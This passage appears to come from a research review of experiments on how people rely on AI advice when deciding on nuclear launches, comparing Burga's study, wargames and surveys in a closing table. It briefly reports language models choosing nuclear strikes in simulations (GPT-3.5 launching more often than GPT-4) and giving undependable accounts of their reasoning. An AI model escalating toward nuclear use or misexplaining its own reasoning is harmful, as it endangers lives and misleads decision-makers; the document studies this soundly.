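Burga leaves open which set of reasons would matter more, but the sets are not independent, because extra effort helps only if there is something to check. Participants could have compared the AI's 67% with 25 indicators on the screen, so a more careful person would probably have noticed the mismatch. A president who cannot inspect the evidence gains much less from being careful.

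A leader's reluctance to launch protects better against false warnings that report a lower risk. A leader who fully trusted the AI but launched only above a 90% risk, instead of the roughly 61% in Burga's experiment, would not launch on a report of 67% but would on a report of 95%. The Soviet system that raised the false alarm in 1983 reported its highest level of confidence, so there is no reason to expect false alarms to come with low confidence.

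Long experience with the aid could have the largest effect. In the earlier calculation for Burga's participants, an alarming report based on calm indicators cut confidence in the aid from 83% to 50%. After 1,000 correct daily reports, confidence would be 99.9%, and the same report, though the clearest sign of a fault, would cut it only to about 99.5%. A crew could easily make the mistake behind this result, which is to count 1,000 quiet days as 1,000 real tests.

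These reasons also apply to different people. Warning crews would have the years of experience, while a president might never have used the aid before. Reluctance to use nuclear weapons would restrain the president, but a crew does not order a launch and only rates its confidence in a threat. Over-reliance could be strongest among the people who see the AI's output first, and the president's caution would come too late to change their rating.

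### Scripts and older models

The AI in Burga's experiment was a script, as were the advisers in the aircraft studies and the weapon that malfunctioned in the Taiwan game. This is an advantage for measuring how people react to advice, because everyone reads the same words and the researcher knows whether the advice is right.

Giving participants a fixed paragraph of AI advice becomes a problem when people would treat the real system differently. A language model of late 2026 can answer questions about its own report. If Burga's participants had been able to ask why such calm indicators added up to a 67% risk, some might have exposed the mistake. Others might have received a fluent explanation and become more confident, as people did in the visual puzzles of Cohen and colleagues. An experiment with a fixed paragraph cannot show which would happen more often. Letting each participant talk to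 a live model would, but no two people would get the same advice. Researchers would then need a larger sample to separate the effect of the AI from chance differences between conversations.

The secrecy of government systems adds another difficulty. A model connected to classified sensors, with instructions written by a defence ministry, could differ from any public chatbot in what it recommends and how it indicates uncertainty.

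Experiments that use real models have the opposite weakness. Their output is genuine, but it shows only how a particular product behaves. In Burga's test, GPT-3.5 launched more than twice as often as GPT-4, although the same company made both. Neither model is a guide to the systems of late 2026, and the newer models in Payne's games will also become outdated.

Language models cannot stand in for the leaders either. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models provide data about the models, not about human behaviour. To deter enemies, states publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Models learn from those statements but not from the doubts that officials express in private. Panda and Reddie also value the discussion after a wargame, when players explain their reasoning. A language model's explanations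 are less dependable, as Burga's test of GPT-3.5 showed.

Some findings should stay valid longer than others. People probably gave more weight to advisers with good records long before AI existed, so Burga's comparison between the reliable AI and the one that failed may hold for future systems. Reactions to the label "AI" alone are likely to change as people get used to the technology. How often a given model recommends nuclear use can change with its next update.

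### What counts as a decision to launch

Studies that seem to be about the same decision often measure different ones. In the Iran surveys, a nuclear strike ends a conventional war against a country without nuclear weapons. Burga's participants could strike first at a nuclear state they thought was about to attack. Players of The Nuclear Biscuit, the virtual-reality simulation, had to respond to an apparent missile attack.

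The consequences of a mistake also differ. In the Iran story, respondents know that the war is real and that Americans will die if the United States refuses to bomb. After a missile warning, the main uncertainty is whether there is a war. Support for bombing Mashhad is therefore weak evidence of whether someone would believe a false alarm.

A survey answer is also easier to give than a launch order, because it is final as soon as the respondent clicks and nobody argues. American advisers cannot veto a president's order, but they can object, ask for confirmation or suggest waiting.

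People's beliefs may carry over to a real crisis better than their stated choices. Participants can sincerely estimate the chance of an attack without imagining killing anyone. Researchers can also pay them for accurate estimates, but cannot offer a realistic incentive for a launch decision. Burga's finding that a trusted AI raised people's risk estimates is probably a safer guide to real behaviour than the finding that 31% of them chose to launch, although stress could distort estimates too.

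### The main studies compared

Burga's is the only study below in which people got advice from an AI and were then asked whether to use nuclear weapons. In the studies that compared AI with human sources, the questions were about aircraft, airstrikes or military action in general. The most realistic simulation of a missile warning had no AI.

| Study | Sample | Realism | Nuclear content | AI source | Same advice from a human? |
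|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burga | 113 people, mostly without expertise | Five short written crises with a time limit and feedback | Pre-emptive strike on North Korea | Scripted report, presented as a language model's | No |
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults in nine countries | Timed identification task | None | Scripted advice | Yes |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 young civilians | Same task | None | Scripted advice | Yes |
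| Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg | US national security experts | Written crisis | No nuclear warning | Intelligence described as AI analysis | Yes |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Replica of a targeting system | None | Replica of a military AI | Yes |
| CSIS wargames | 29 security professionals | Group game with a scripted rival | Risk of nuclear escalation | A rival's AI, described in a briefing | No aid |
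| Lamparth and colleagues | 214 experts in 48 teams | Group game with a scripted accident | None | Scripted AI weapon | No aid |
| Schwartz and Horowitz | About 1,860 members of the British public and 117 MPs | Written crisis | Russian nuclear threat | A rival's automated launch system | No aid |
| Schneider and colleagues | 580 players in 115 teams | Group game with two crises | Nuclear alert and use | None | No aid |
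| The Nuclear Biscuit | Students and policy professionals | Virtual reality, with advisers and a countdown | Warning of a Russian missile attack | None | Human advisers only |
| Sagan and Valentino | 780 American adults | Written news story | Strike to end a war with Iran | None | No aid |
| Slovic and colleagues | 2,957 American adults | Written news story | Strike to end a war with Iran | None | No aid |
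| Pauly | Officials and officers in 26 historical games | Group games, some with very senior players | Possible nuclear use | None | No aid |
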